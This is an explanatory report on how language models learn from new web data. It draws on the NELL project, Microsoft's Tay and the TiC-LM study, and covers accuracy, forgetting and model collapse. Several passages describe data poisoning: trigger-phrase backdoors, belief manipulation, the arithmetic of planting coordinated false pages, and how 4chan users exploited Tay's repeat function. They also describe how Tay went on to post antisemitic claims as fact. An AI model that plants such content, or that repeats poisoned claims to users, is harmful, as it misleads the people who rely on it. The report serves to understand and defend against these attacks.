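# Continual learning from web data: effects on model accuracy and exposure to data poisoning

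## How models take in new web material, and when agreement between sources is evidence

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. The training data does not include anything published after training ends, so developers train models further on newer pages, have them search the web when a user asks a question, or both.

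When a model takes in new web material, its answers come to depend on text that nobody has checked in full. Newer pages contain more recent facts, and comparing several pages on one subject gives some chance of noticing which of them is wrong. But anyone can publish a web page, and a group that publishes many can make a false claim look widely accepted.

### From crawled pages to stored knowledge

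Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. Software called a crawler visits web pages and saves their text. The training program then runs the model over that text and, at each point, checks what probability the model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that came next. The usual penalty is −ln p, where p is that probability, so the penalty is 0.69 for a token predicted at 50% and 4.6 for one predicted at 1%. The program reduces the penalty by adjusting the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The formula doesn't take truth into account, so the program lowers the penalty on a false sentence by making that sentence more probable.

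Chatbots go through a further stage, post-training, in which developers use example conversations and human ratings to make the model follow instructions. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that developers often check post-training data by hand, while pretraining data is too large to check this way.

Web training data often comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that appears in regular snapshots. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes how FineWeb, an English collection of 15 trillion tokens, was built from 96 snapshots by filtering out low-quality pages and removing near-duplicates. FineWeb's makers removed duplicates only within each snapshot, because doing so across snapshots left worse text, including more advertising and incoherent keyword lists. A page that stays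 online for years can therefore enter the data several times. The software finds duplicates by comparing runs of five words, so it reduces copies of an article on ten sites to one document but can keep ten reworded versions of the same claim.

### Two ways to stay current

Continual pretraining means training an existing model further on newly collected text, which changes its stored knowledge. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes it as turning pretraining from a one-off procedure into a series of stages over changing text. The known hazard is that the model forgets earlier knowledge, which developers can limit by mixing old data into the update (replay).

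Öncel and colleagues further trained six open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, small by commercial standards, on web pages from after each model's original training data ended. They then tested the models with true/false and multiple-choice questions drawn from daily news. Five of the six improved on questions about events after the old cutoff, and the average gain was 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores on older events also rose, by 0.027 on average. The researchers attribute this mainly to overlap between crawls. Only 30–40% of the web addresses in their snapshots were new, so the update repeated much old material. General abilities barely changed. Training on a carefully filtered set of 6 billion tokens worked about as well as training on a more loosely filtered set of 40 billion.

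An update that improves accuracy overall can still make many individual answers wrong. On true/false questions about recent events, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 model went from wrong to right on 25.3% and from right to wrong on 13.1%.

Live search does not change the model's parameters. The system finds web pages that match the user's question and adds their text to the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes this method, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. The answer can be as current as the pages and can cite them. When a model works from stored knowledge alone, the user has no easy way to check where a statement came from, a problem Sadeddine and colleagues call a "source barrier".

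The two routes also differ in how widely errors spread and how long they last. A bad page in a search result affects only the answers for which the system fetches it, and only until the search engine drops it. Once a false claim is in the model's parameters, it can affect any answer on the subject, even after the original page is taken down.

### What developers disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what each summary must contain at minimum, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The summaries and the companies' product pages give a rough picture of current practice.

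OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including Common Crawl and pages from the company's own crawler, GPTBot. The crawl period runs from about March 2013, before OpenAI existed, to May 2026. Some of the other data dates from as late as August 2026, and the model went on sale in Europe on 3 September. The company states that the model is not a modification of an earlier one. OpenAI's developer page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its stored knowledge ends, as 30 April 2026.

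For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) likewise reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training data. It lists Common Crawl and pages that Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot, collected between March 2024 and July 2026. Anthropic writes in its help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* that it is "constantly updating" the data, but that each model has a cutoff. The cutoffs move in steps: Claude Fable 5 was released on 9 June 2026 with a January cutoff, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page, and the next version, released twelve weeks later, has a June cutoff, according to the *Claude Fable 5.1* page. Anthropic's *Models overview* also lists June for Fable 5.2, so a new version does not always have newer knowledge. The dates alone do not show whether Anthropic trained an existing model further or started again.

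Google's documentation comes closest to showing a model being updated. In its training summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family, Google (2026) states that it built the later members on Gemini 3 Pro. According to Google DeepMind's model card for *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, the model has a cutoff of March 2026, but in some domains its knowledge may stop at January 2025, as in the rest of the Gemini 3 family. This is what one would expect if Google had added recent material to an older base.

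All three companies release models with fixed cutoffs, and the gap between cutoff and release can be a few months. They disclose much less about where the text came from. OpenAI and Anthropic describe the sites they crawled only by type, such as "technical documentation" or "legal and government resources", and name none of them. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, which grades the summaries, gave GPT-6 Astra's a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5's a C and a D+. It also listed 46 models for which it could find no summary. Outsiders have no way to find out how much weight a particular website had in one of these models.

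### Data poisoning

Data poisoning means placing text where a model will learn from it, to change what the model does or says. For example, someone might put a wrong birthday for a composer on a few hundred web pages, hoping that future chatbots will repeat it. Sadeddine and colleagues count Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an early case. Microsoft shut Tay down after 16 hours in 2016 because hostile users had got it to post offensive messages.

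A backdoor is a poisoned behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger phrase is present. In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the model answered ordinary questions normally but produced random characters whenever the trigger appeared. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal this, since a tester would have to know the phrase.

Belief manipulation needs no trigger. It makes the model favor a chosen claim or product in everyday use, such as HP printers over Epson ones. Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to say that California is larger than Texas. When asked, it gave invented areas of 126,500 square miles for California and 121,500 for Texas. (Texas is about 60% larger.) Anyone who asks about the subject may get the false answer, so belief manipulation is more like ordinary propaganda and advertising than triggered attacks are.

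### When a majority is evidence

Taking in more of the web could make a model more accurate or less. More sources may expose errors, because a mistake on one site stands out against the others. But open publishing also lets an organised group manufacture agreement, so a model that takes in more of the web may take in more of what the group has planted. Simple voting arithmetic supports either outcome, depending on how the sources relate to each other.

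If eleven websites each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority answer is more reliable than any single site's. A reader who adopts the majority answer is right if at least six sites are right. The probability of that is the sum of C(11, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(11−k) for k from 6 to 11, where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k sites out of eleven. The sum is about 92%.

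Now suppose all eleven copied their answer from a single site. The reader still sees eleven pages that agree, but the chance that they are right is 70%, the same as for the original, because the copies add no evidence.

In the final case, the eleven independent sites stay as they were, but one person adds six coordinated pages that all give the same false answer, which could be done in an afternoon. The true answer now needs nine of the seventeen votes, all from the eleven honest sites, and it gets them about 31% of the time. With four planted pages the figure would be 57%, and with eight it would be 11%. To get back to 92% against six planted pages, the reader would need 24 more independent sites, for a total of 35.

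The yes-or-no format makes this look somewhat worse than it often is, because every honest mistake adds a vote to the planted answer. When a question has many possible wrong answers and the honest mistakes scatter among them, seven correct sites are enough to outnumber the six planted pages, and the correct answer wins 79% of the time. Detecting copied claims helps just as much, since a reader who counted the six pages as one source would also get the correct answer 79% of the time, even on a yes-or-no question.

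The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the favourable case in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states his theorem in modern form. If voters are each right with the same probability above one half, and whether one is right is independent of whether the others are, then the chance of a correct majority rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty. If eleven independent sites are each right only 30% of the time, the majority is right about 8% of the time, and adding more sites lowers that further. Copying breaks the independence condition. The six coordinated pages break both conditions, since each is always wrong and their errors are coordinated.

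Independence can fail without any copying or conspiracy. Two reporters who have never met will make the same mistake if both rely on the same faulty press release. Dietrich and Spiekermann's encyclopedia entry calls such influences common causes, and notes that they usually push voters toward the same errors. The standard fix is to treat the shared evidence as given and require independence only beyond that, but then the other condition, that each voter is right more often than not, may fail. People can meet it across all questions and still be wrong more often than not where the shared evidence misleads, such as in trials with "seemingly honest but lying witnesses". Similarly, a website that is 70% reliable on average over many topics may be less reliable on some of them, and an organised group can choose which topic to target.

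Experiments are needed to show how a language model handles repeated claims, because it does not literally count the sources that make each one. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested this for text placed in the prompt, as in live search. The table gives the share of claims that four models accepted under different conditions.

| Material in the prompt | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini Flash | Gemini Pro |
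| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One report | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Three copies, three outlets | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Three copies, with a note that they share one source | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Three different wordings | 0.34 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Three different wordings, with a note that they are rewrites | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.36 |

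Three copies of a report provide no more evidence than one, so acceptance rates should not have changed. But Llama 3.2's rate rose from 6% to 71% when the copies carried the names of three outlets, and a note explaining that they shared a source made no difference. Gemini Pro responded to the note by rejecting every claim, including true ones and ones it would have accepted from a single report. The note seems to have acted as a warning sign. Gemini Flash's rate stayed fairly close to its single-report level, but it already accepted almost everything.

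*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found a similar weakness when it tested a table of facts from a civil registry against tables from social media users. In one version, the same user's table appeared twice, which weakened the models' usual preference for more credible sources. Telling Google's Gemma models to consider credibility and repetition reduced the effect without removing it.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports slightly better results, with most of the tested models showing some sensitivity to whether messages depended on each other. But a claimed source changed how much weight models gave a message, even when nothing in the text authenticated the claim. Models were also more likely to adopt an outside error when it matched a wrong answer they already rated as plausible. They are therefore more likely to accept a plausible planted falsehood than an outlandish one,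 even before anyone repeats it.

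## NELL: a program that read the web every day from 2010

In January 2010, Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon University started the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), a program that repeatedly extracted facts from web pages and retrained itself on the facts it had accepted. Unlike language models, NELL had a separate step for counting the evidence behind a claim. It ran continuously for over seven years and stored its facts in a database that people could read and grade, so its errors are unusually well documented.

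Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues describe NELL's first version and its first 67 days in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (2010). They expected the program to benefit from the web's "vast redundancy", because many pages state the same fact in different ways, giving a program several chances to find it and several pieces of evidence for it.

### One cycle

The researchers began with 123 categories, such as cities, birds and baked goods, and 55 relations, such as which team plays which sport. They supplied 10 to 15 correct examples of each. They also specified which categories exclude each other and which kinds of things each relation connects, so that a sport could not appear where a team belonged.

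Four extractors then proposed new facts, each from different evidence. The pattern learner looked for wording that surrounds known examples. If known cities often follow "mayor of", other names in that position are probably cities too. It used 2 billion sentences from a fixed 2009 crawl of 500 million pages, which means that much of what NELL read each day was text it had already read. The list reader searched the live web for pages that mention several known examples together, then took the other items from their lists and tables. A third extractor ignored context and looked only at the form of a phrase. For example, it treated the ending "peak" as evidence that a phrase named a mountain.

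The fourth, a rule learner, worked from facts already in the database. One of its rules was that an athlete who plays for a team plays in that team's league. The learner ran every ten cycles, and a person spent a few minutes checking the new rules and approved 92% of them. One rejected rule implied that blogs in the media business are New York newspapers.

The pattern learner and the list reader scored each candidate with the formula 1 − 0.5^c, where c is the number of patterns (or list templates) that had produced it. Three gave a score of 0.875 and four gave 0.94. The program promoted a candidate to a "belief" if one extractor scored it above 0.9, which for these two meant at least four patterns or templates, or if several extractors proposed it with lower scores. It rejected candidates that broke the constraints, such as a phrase it had already accepted in an excluded category. The first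 version never removed a belief.

Finally, the extractors retrained on the enlarged database, using the new beliefs as examples to learn new patterns, which found more candidates. Each cycle took about a day.

### Why agreement should have worked, and how it failed

NELL's design depended on its extractors making different mistakes. If two extractors are each wrong about 10% of candidates, and their errors are independent, both are wrong about the same candidate only 1% of the time. The same reasoning applied to the votes of the eleven websites. The scoring formula relies on a similar assumption, since each pattern should halve the remaining doubt only if it adds new evidence.

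NELL's cross-checks mostly tested whether it had read pages correctly. When two extractors agreed, the program was less likely to have misunderstood a page, but both could have correctly read the same false statement. Unlike the later method Knowledge-Based Trust, NELL did not score whole websites for reliability.

Retraining also allowed mistakes to spread, a problem researchers call semantic drift. Once a wrong phrase enters a category, the program learns the wording around it and uses that wording to add more phrases of the wrong kind.

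The best-known case is the baked goods category. NELL correctly classified cookies as baked goods, but many web pages use the word for the small files that websites store in a browser. From such pages, the pattern learner learned "X are enabled in" as a sign of a baked good, and it proposed "persistent cookies". The extractor that used word forms gave high scores to anything ending in "cookies", so NELL accepted the phrase. Carlson and colleagues acknowledge that the two extractors' errors were not fully independent. Here the same ambiguous word caused both errors, so the extractors' agreement was very little evidence that the phrase named a baked good.

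Moral Machines' *Machine Learning Project at Carnegie Mellon* (2010) reproduces parts of a New York Times article in which Mitchell described how one error led to a "whole avalanche of mistakes". NELL had classified "Internet cookies" as a baked good and had read the sentence "I deleted my Internet cookies". When it then read "I deleted my files", it concluded that files were probably baked goods too.

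### The first 67 days

NELL completed 66 cycles in 67 days and accepted 242,453 beliefs. Human judges checked 100 randomly chosen beliefs from each third of the run to estimate precision, the share of accepted beliefs that are correct. The last column below is the estimated error rate multiplied by the number of beliefs added.

| Cycles | Beliefs added | Estimated precision | Implied wrong beliefs |
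| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | about 8,900 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | about 22,600 |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | about 32,700 |

Over the whole run, precision was about 74%. Each estimate came from a sample of 100 and could be off by up to ten points, which is too little to explain the fall from 90% to 57%. Because NELL did not keep track of time, the judges also counted facts as correct if they had once been true, such as the name of a team's former coach. The figures therefore don't count outdated facts as errors, although such errors matter a lot for a system meant to stay current.

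Errors were concentrated in a few of the seven categories and seven relations that Carlson and colleagues examined more closely. Precision stayed above 90% for most of them, but for card games it fell from 40% to 20% to 0%, in samples of 25. The researchers attributed this to casino spam, from which NELL extracted "card games" such as "deposit casino bonuses free online list". The spammers were presumably trying to fool search engines rather than NELL.

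Meanwhile, the more accurate categories were running out of members that were easy to find. NELL added 4,311 cities in the first third of the run and 1,002 in the last, while the number of card games it added rose from 584 to 2,472. Card games' share of new beliefs in the seven sampled categories rose from 6% to 38%. Overall precision can therefore fall sharply even when most categories are still accurate.

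Carlson and colleagues give two reasons for the decline. NELL found the easiest facts first, so later ones needed better extractors to reach the same precision. It also trained on its own mistakes, which led it to make more. Their figures do not separate the two effects.

### What human correction added

NELL ran without human supervision for roughly its first six months, apart from the quick check of new rules, according to a project statement that History of Information quotes. By then, about a quarter of the categories and relations were much less accurate than the rest. Starting in June 2010, the researchers scanned each category and relation for about five minutes every two weeks and corrected blatant errors, according to the article in Moral Machines. For the original 178 categories and relations, that comes to about 15 hours of work every two weeks.

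By October NELL held 390,000 facts with an estimated accuracy of 87%, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Aiming to Learn as We Do, a Machine Teaches Itself* (2010). Carnegie Mellon's *NELL* page puts the October total at nearly 440,000 beliefs. By either count, the database was much larger than it had been after 67 days, and its estimated accuracy was higher. Human correction is the most likely explanation for the higher accuracy, though the two accuracy estimates may have used different methods, and the researchers were still developing the program.

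*Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) reports that by July 2017 NELL had completed 1,064 cycles and held about 117 million beliefs. Only 3.81 million of these, about 3%, counted as high-confidence, meaning that one extractor scored them at least 0.9 or several proposed them independently. The program had grown to 293 categories and 461 relations, and it could now delete beliefs that lost their support.

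To test whether NELL's reading had improved, the researchers retrained its extractors on versions of its database from twelve points between 2010 and 2016. They then graded about 11,000 of the resulting predictions by hand, excluding anything on which people had already given feedback. Mean average precision, which is higher when correct answers are nearer the top of a program's list and has a maximum of 1, rose over the years but stayed below 0.6. Accuracy varied widely by subject. More than 95% of the most confident predictions were right for rivers and body parts, but well under half were right for national capitals.

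After the early decline, NELL's accuracy improved over the long run, with help from human feedback. During its first 802 cycles, people gave it 85,088 pieces of feedback, an average of 2.4 per category or relation per month. Nearly all of them marked a belief as wrong. In the first two years most came from the research team, and later most came from visitors to the project's website and followers of its Twitter account. Corrections also served as training examples, so marking "Internet cookies" as wrong could both remove that entry and weaken the patterns that had led NELL to add "files".

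NELL had no parallel run without corrections, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from them. The corrections did not catch every error. In 2018 NELL still classified with high confidence phrases ending in "layer", including "cloud layer", as positions in sports teams.

### Tay

NELL went wrong without being attacked, whereas Microsoft's chatbot Tay went wrong because people set out to make it do so. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016, with the persona of a young American woman. Fortune (2016) quotes the company's pitch: "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets." Tay was soon posting praise of Hitler, and Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours.

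Microsoft first said of Tay, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate," according to Fortune. A spokesperson later blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", as eWeek reported in *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. On 25 March, Peter Lee, a vice president at Microsoft Research, apologised and wrote that the attackers had exploited a vulnerability. These explanations don't show how much Tay had learned.

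Some of Tay's worst posts involved no learning. Tay had a "repeat after me" function, which an IEEE Spectrum article in the AI Incident Database describes as built in. Users typed something offensive and Tay repeated it in a post. The personal blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) reconstructed the day from threads on 4chan, the message board where much of the campaign was organised. The first thread opened at 11:00, and by the blog's account nearly six hours of ordinary trolling did not poison Tay. At about 16:50 a user came across the repeat function, and instructions were on 4chan five minutes later.

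Other posts did more than repeat users' words. Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), a University of Texas case study, describes a user who suggested that Jews were probably behind the September 11 attacks, adding that he did not really know. Tay soon dropped the hedge and posted the claim as fact. This is worse than repeating on request, because Tay presented the claim as its own. But it doesn't prove that Tay had changed permanently, because a chatbot can reword what a user has just typed without storing it, much as a model with live search can use a page without changing its parameters.

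Abuse aimed at people who had done nothing to prompt it would be better evidence of learning. According to a MITRE ATLAS case study, as copied on PromptRiskDB, the repeated phrases skewed Tay's data, and Tay then used similar language unprompted with innocent users. MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. If the case study is right, Tay was a real case of data poisoning, carried out through the repeat function. Without technical details from Microsoft, it is hard to tell how many of the posts resulted from such learning.

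NELL took weeks to fail, compared with hours for Tay. This was partly because a single user's message could be enough for Tay to post a claim, while NELL needed several patterns or extractors to agree.

### How well cross-checking held up

Cross-checking did not stop errors from building up in NELL. More than half of the beliefs accepted in the 67-day run had support from more than one extractor, yet the last third of the run added about 32,700 wrong beliefs. It would have added about 7,600 if precision had held at 90%.

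Cross-checking probably slowed the build-up, but the evidence is less direct because the researchers did not run NELL without it for comparison. Carlson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which constraints between categories reduced drift. Some of NELL's later failures fit that explanation. It did badly at listing machine-learning authors, often naming computer scientists from other fields. Mitchell and colleagues think it would have done better if it had also had categories for researchers in neighbouring fields, which could have ruled those names out.

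The same group also studied whether a program could use agreement to estimate its own accuracy, with no human grading. Suppose three extractors answer the same yes-or-no questions, are right with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, and make independent errors. Extractors 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). This rearranges to 2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1). Combining the equations for all three pairs gives

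(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1).

If extractors 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, 1 and 3 agree 66% of the time, and 2 and 3 agree 62% of the time, their accuracies must be 90%, 80% and 70%, provided each does better than chance.

NELL's extractors did not fully meet the independence condition. When the researchers relaxed the condition, their accuracy estimates for 15 categories were on average within one percentage point of the true values. By 2018 they had not yet built the method into NELL. The method still requires the extractors to make at least somewhat different mistakes. If all three make exactly the same mistakes, they always agree, and the formula above gives an accuracy of 100% however many of their answers are wrong.

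## TiC-LM: updating a language model with ten years of monthly web crawls

Unlike NELL, which stored its beliefs as separate entries and could add one while leaving the others in place, a language model stores everything in the same parameters, so training on new text can damage what it learned from old text. *TiC-LM*, by Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) at Apple and the University of Washington, measured this damage over eleven years of web crawls. It also tested whether monthly updates could replace the usual practice of training a new model from scratch on all the crawls together.

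### The design

TiC-LM turned 114 monthly Common Crawl snapshots, from May 2013 to July 2024, into a dataset of 2.9 trillion tokens. The researchers prepared each month without using anything from later months. They removed near-duplicates only within a month, so that a Wikipedia page could reappear after a few of its facts had changed. They also left out a common quality filter because its training text came from all periods and included examples written by GPT-4.

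TiC-LM first trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 110 billion tokens from May 2013, then updated it on the other 113 monthly snapshots in order, using the same number of tokens each month. The larger runs used 440 billion tokens in total, including about 2.9 billion for each monthly update, and the smaller runs used 220 billion in total.

For comparison, the researchers trained seven models from scratch, with data cutoffs roughly two years apart, each on all the monthly crawls up to its cutoff. The seven training runs used 1.16 trillion tokens in total, 2.6 times as many as a 440-billion-token run.

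The time-stamped tests measured how well each model predicted text from a given month:

- For general web text, the score was the average penalty, −ln p, on pages kept out of training. Researchers call this held-out loss.
- For Wikipedia, the researchers compared successive versions of the encyclopedia and separated changed passages from unchanged ones. They scored only proper nouns, which brings the test closer to factual knowledge.
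- For StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, they scored answers that the person asking had accepted.
- For code, they used the documentation of successive versions of two programming libraries, NumPy and PyTorch.

TiC-LM subtracted the score of the last retrained model, from July 2024, from each model's score, so zero means as good as the retrained model and lower is better. A score of 0.08 means that the model gave the correct next token a probability about 8% lower than the retrained model did, on (geometric) average.

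### Learning rates, forgetting and replay

After each batch of text, training adjusts the model's parameters, and the learning rate sets how large the adjustment is. In ordinary training, the rate climbs to a peak and then falls along a cosine curve until training ends. A model that gets new data every month has no fixed end to its training, so the simplest approach is to repeat the rise and fall each month. Li and colleagues found that the monthly peak had to be 30 times lower than the peak in the first round of training. They chose this peak using only the first ten months, since a real developer could not tune on future data.

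This repeated schedule gave the best results on the current month's text but also caused the most forgetting. TiC-LM also tests an "autoregressive" schedule, which lowers the peak learning rate from one month to the next. Training on later months then changes the model less, so it forgets less but also learns less.

Replay reserves part of each month's training tokens for older data. If the current month t gets a share α, each earlier month gets (1 − α)/(t − 1). In one version, every month gets an equal share, so α = 1/t. By the last update, the newest crawl gets only about 26 million of the 2.9 billion tokens. In the other version, α is always one half, so at the last update the newest crawl gets about 1.5 billion tokens and each older one about 13 million. Replay can also expose the model again to any poisoned documents in the old crawls.

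The table shows the results on general web text for the 440-billion-token runs and for the retrained models.

| Method | Older months | Current month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No replay | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| No replay, falling peaks | 0.058 | −0.002 |
| Half replay | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Half replay, falling peaks | −0.002 | 0.016 |
| Equal share for every month | 0.001 | 0.044 |
| Retraining every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 |

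Training on an even mix of old and new data, with a learning-rate peak that fell from month to month, nearly matched retraining from scratch on older months and beat it on current ones, using 2.6 times less computation. Retraining does poorly on current months in this comparison because the latest retrained model is often a year or more old. A developer who retrained every month would not have this problem.

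The updated model had also trained on more data. By July 2024 it had seen 440 billion tokens, while the last retrained model had seen 220 billion. When limited to 220 billion tokens, the same updating method scored 0.025 on older months and 0.055 on current ones, both worse than retraining. The saving comes from reusing one model instead of starting again seven times. The results don't show that a model learns more from the same amount of text when it is updated monthly.

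The researchers also tried penalizing changes to the parameters that mattered most for older months. This reduced forgetting to 0.055, but replay reduced it much more.

### Where replay helps and where it hurts

Replay helps when old pages are still useful. The next table gives current-month scores by subject, all with the repeated schedule.

| Test | No replay | Half replay | Equal share | Retraining |
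| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PyTorch documentation | −0.045 | −0.002 | 0.086 | 0.000 |
| Stack Overflow (programming) | 0.053 | 0.072 | 0.090 | 0.074 |
| Wikipedia, changed passages | 0.035 | 0.037 | 0.045 | 0.052 |
| NumPy documentation | 0.109 | 0.049 | 0.026 | 0.013 |
| StackExchange mathematics | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.026 | −0.028 |

PyTorch came out in 2016, so replay uses part of the training budget on pages from before it existed. For mathematics, crawls from before February 2016 were the most useful, and the model did better with more replay. Using one replay share for the whole web therefore makes the model worse at some subjects.

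Replay made little difference to scores on Wikipedia passages. Even without it, scores for a given month's passages often peaked years after the model trained on that month's crawl. Facts that remain true keep appearing on newer pages, so a model can learn them again.

### From prediction to factual accuracy

None of the time-stamped tests checked whether the model chose a true claim over a false one. Li and colleagues wrote fill-in-the-blank questions, such as one on Douglas Adams' most notable work, but the models did so badly on them that the comparisons were mostly noise. They also measured accuracy on 22 standard tasks not tied to dates, where the final model with half replay scored 50.1 and the last retrained model scored 50.6. TiC-LM therefore provides good evidence about keeping a model current but little about whether it can tell which of two sources is right.

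Several studies from 2026 measured factual accuracy directly. Öncel and colleagues got their average gains without deliberate replay, but across 191 combinations of models and settings, a model lost about 0.6 previously correct answers for each new correct answer it gained. Gains still exceeded losses in 82% of the combinations. TiC-LM found much worse forgetting without replay, even though its crawls also revisit old pages. The most likely reason is that Öncel and colleagues updated each model once, while TiC-LM made 113 updates in a row.

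Some of the gain may not come from reading about the events. Öncel and colleagues also asked about articles published after the models' last training page. Five of the six models still improved, and the average gain across all six was 0.028. General background knowledge could explain this, or the models may have become better at answering such questions.

Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) found in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* that falling loss is a poor guide to what a model has learned. They trained three models repeatedly on the latest versions of 9,171 Wikipedia pages connected with 100 people and places, and asked ten questions about each person or place after every pass. The loss fell steadily, but recall went up and down. Recall for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model rose from about 41% to 49% after two passes and then declined.

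Putting the pages in the prompt worked at least as well as training on them. For people and places that the original training data rarely mentioned, OLMo's best score after training on the pages was 42%. It scored 47% when the system had to find the relevant text among all the pages, and 61% when it received the right page. The training results probably overstate how unstable a normal update would be, because repeated passes over a small set of pages are a harsher test than one pass over a broad crawl.

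O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a 4-billion-parameter model twenty invented facts, one after another. Most contradicted common knowledge, such as the claim that a metal melts when it gets cold. When the model was trained on a single statement of each fact, repeated in two formats, it correctly answered only 1% of questions about the earlier facts at the end of training. With 24 varied examples per fact, it correctly answered 46%.

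In a further experiment, retention depended on how the later facts were taught. The model retained an early fact about 46% of the time when the ten facts after it were taught with varied examples, and about 8% of the time when they were taught as repeated statements. Forgetting was also incomplete, because even when the model no longer answered any question about a fact correctly, the statement of that fact typically kept 69% of the increase in log probability it had gained from training.

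These results are relevant to false claims because the model learned the invented facts even though they were false or meaningless. Varied wording also made the facts easier for the model to use, and filters for duplicate pages can miss reworded copies.

The largest reported gain comes from *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026), which used much tidier data. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on current facts rose from 42% to 98% after training on dated records about people, with each person's recent records in chronological order. Ordinary web pages rarely have such reliable dates.

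### AI-written text in the crawls

Most of TiC-LM's crawls date from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. A developer who updates a model today collects far more text written by earlier models. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

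*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, gives a much lower figure of 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, the share was over a third. Both teams used the Open Pangram detector. Bestvater and colleagues counted the pages it flagged, while Visokay and colleagues added a second detector for English pages and corrected for false alarms and misses. The overall figure depends a lot on the method.

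In both studies, AI-written text was unevenly spread. Bestvater and colleagues found it on around 10% of .com pages but only about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many other well-linked sites link to them, and estimated 11.6% for the most central group and 27.5% for the least central. Most of the growth came from small, poorly connected sites. A developer could therefore avoid much AI-written text by favoring central sites, but would lose many pages from small businesses, local organizations and individuals.

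### Model collapse

Model collapse is the decline that can occur when models train on the output of earlier models. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), rare material disappears first, and later the output becomes narrow and repetitive.

Sampling alone can cause facts to disappear when models train on other models' output. If a fact appears in one of every 1,000 documents and a model reproduces that frequency perfectly, there is a 37% chance that none of the next 1,000 documents it writes will mention the fact. If that happens, a second model trained only on those documents cannot learn the fact, and neither can any model after it. Real models also introduce errors because their capacity is limited and their training is imperfect.

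The main reply is that developers don't throw the old documents away. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained small language models, of 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new set of stories for the next one. When the new stories replaced the old ones, loss rose with every generation. When the researchers kept all the earlier stories, including the originals, loss stayed level or fell. (The "originals" were themselves written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so this tests repeated copying better than it tests the difference between human and AI text.)

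They also proved a version of this for linear regression, where a program fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each generation's data replace the previous data, the errors add up, and after ten generations the expected squared error is ten times what it was after the first. If the data accumulate, the newest batch makes up 1/i of the total in generation i and adds an error proportional to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below about 1.64, so the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its value after the first generation.

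Keeping old data is close to what developers do. For example, the training data for the open model *Olmo 3* (2025) combines 104 Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to 2024. Replay likewise keeps old data in training when a model is updated monthly, although TiC-LM did not test it against AI-written text. An update without replay is closer to the dangerous case, but each new crawl still contains plenty of human writing.

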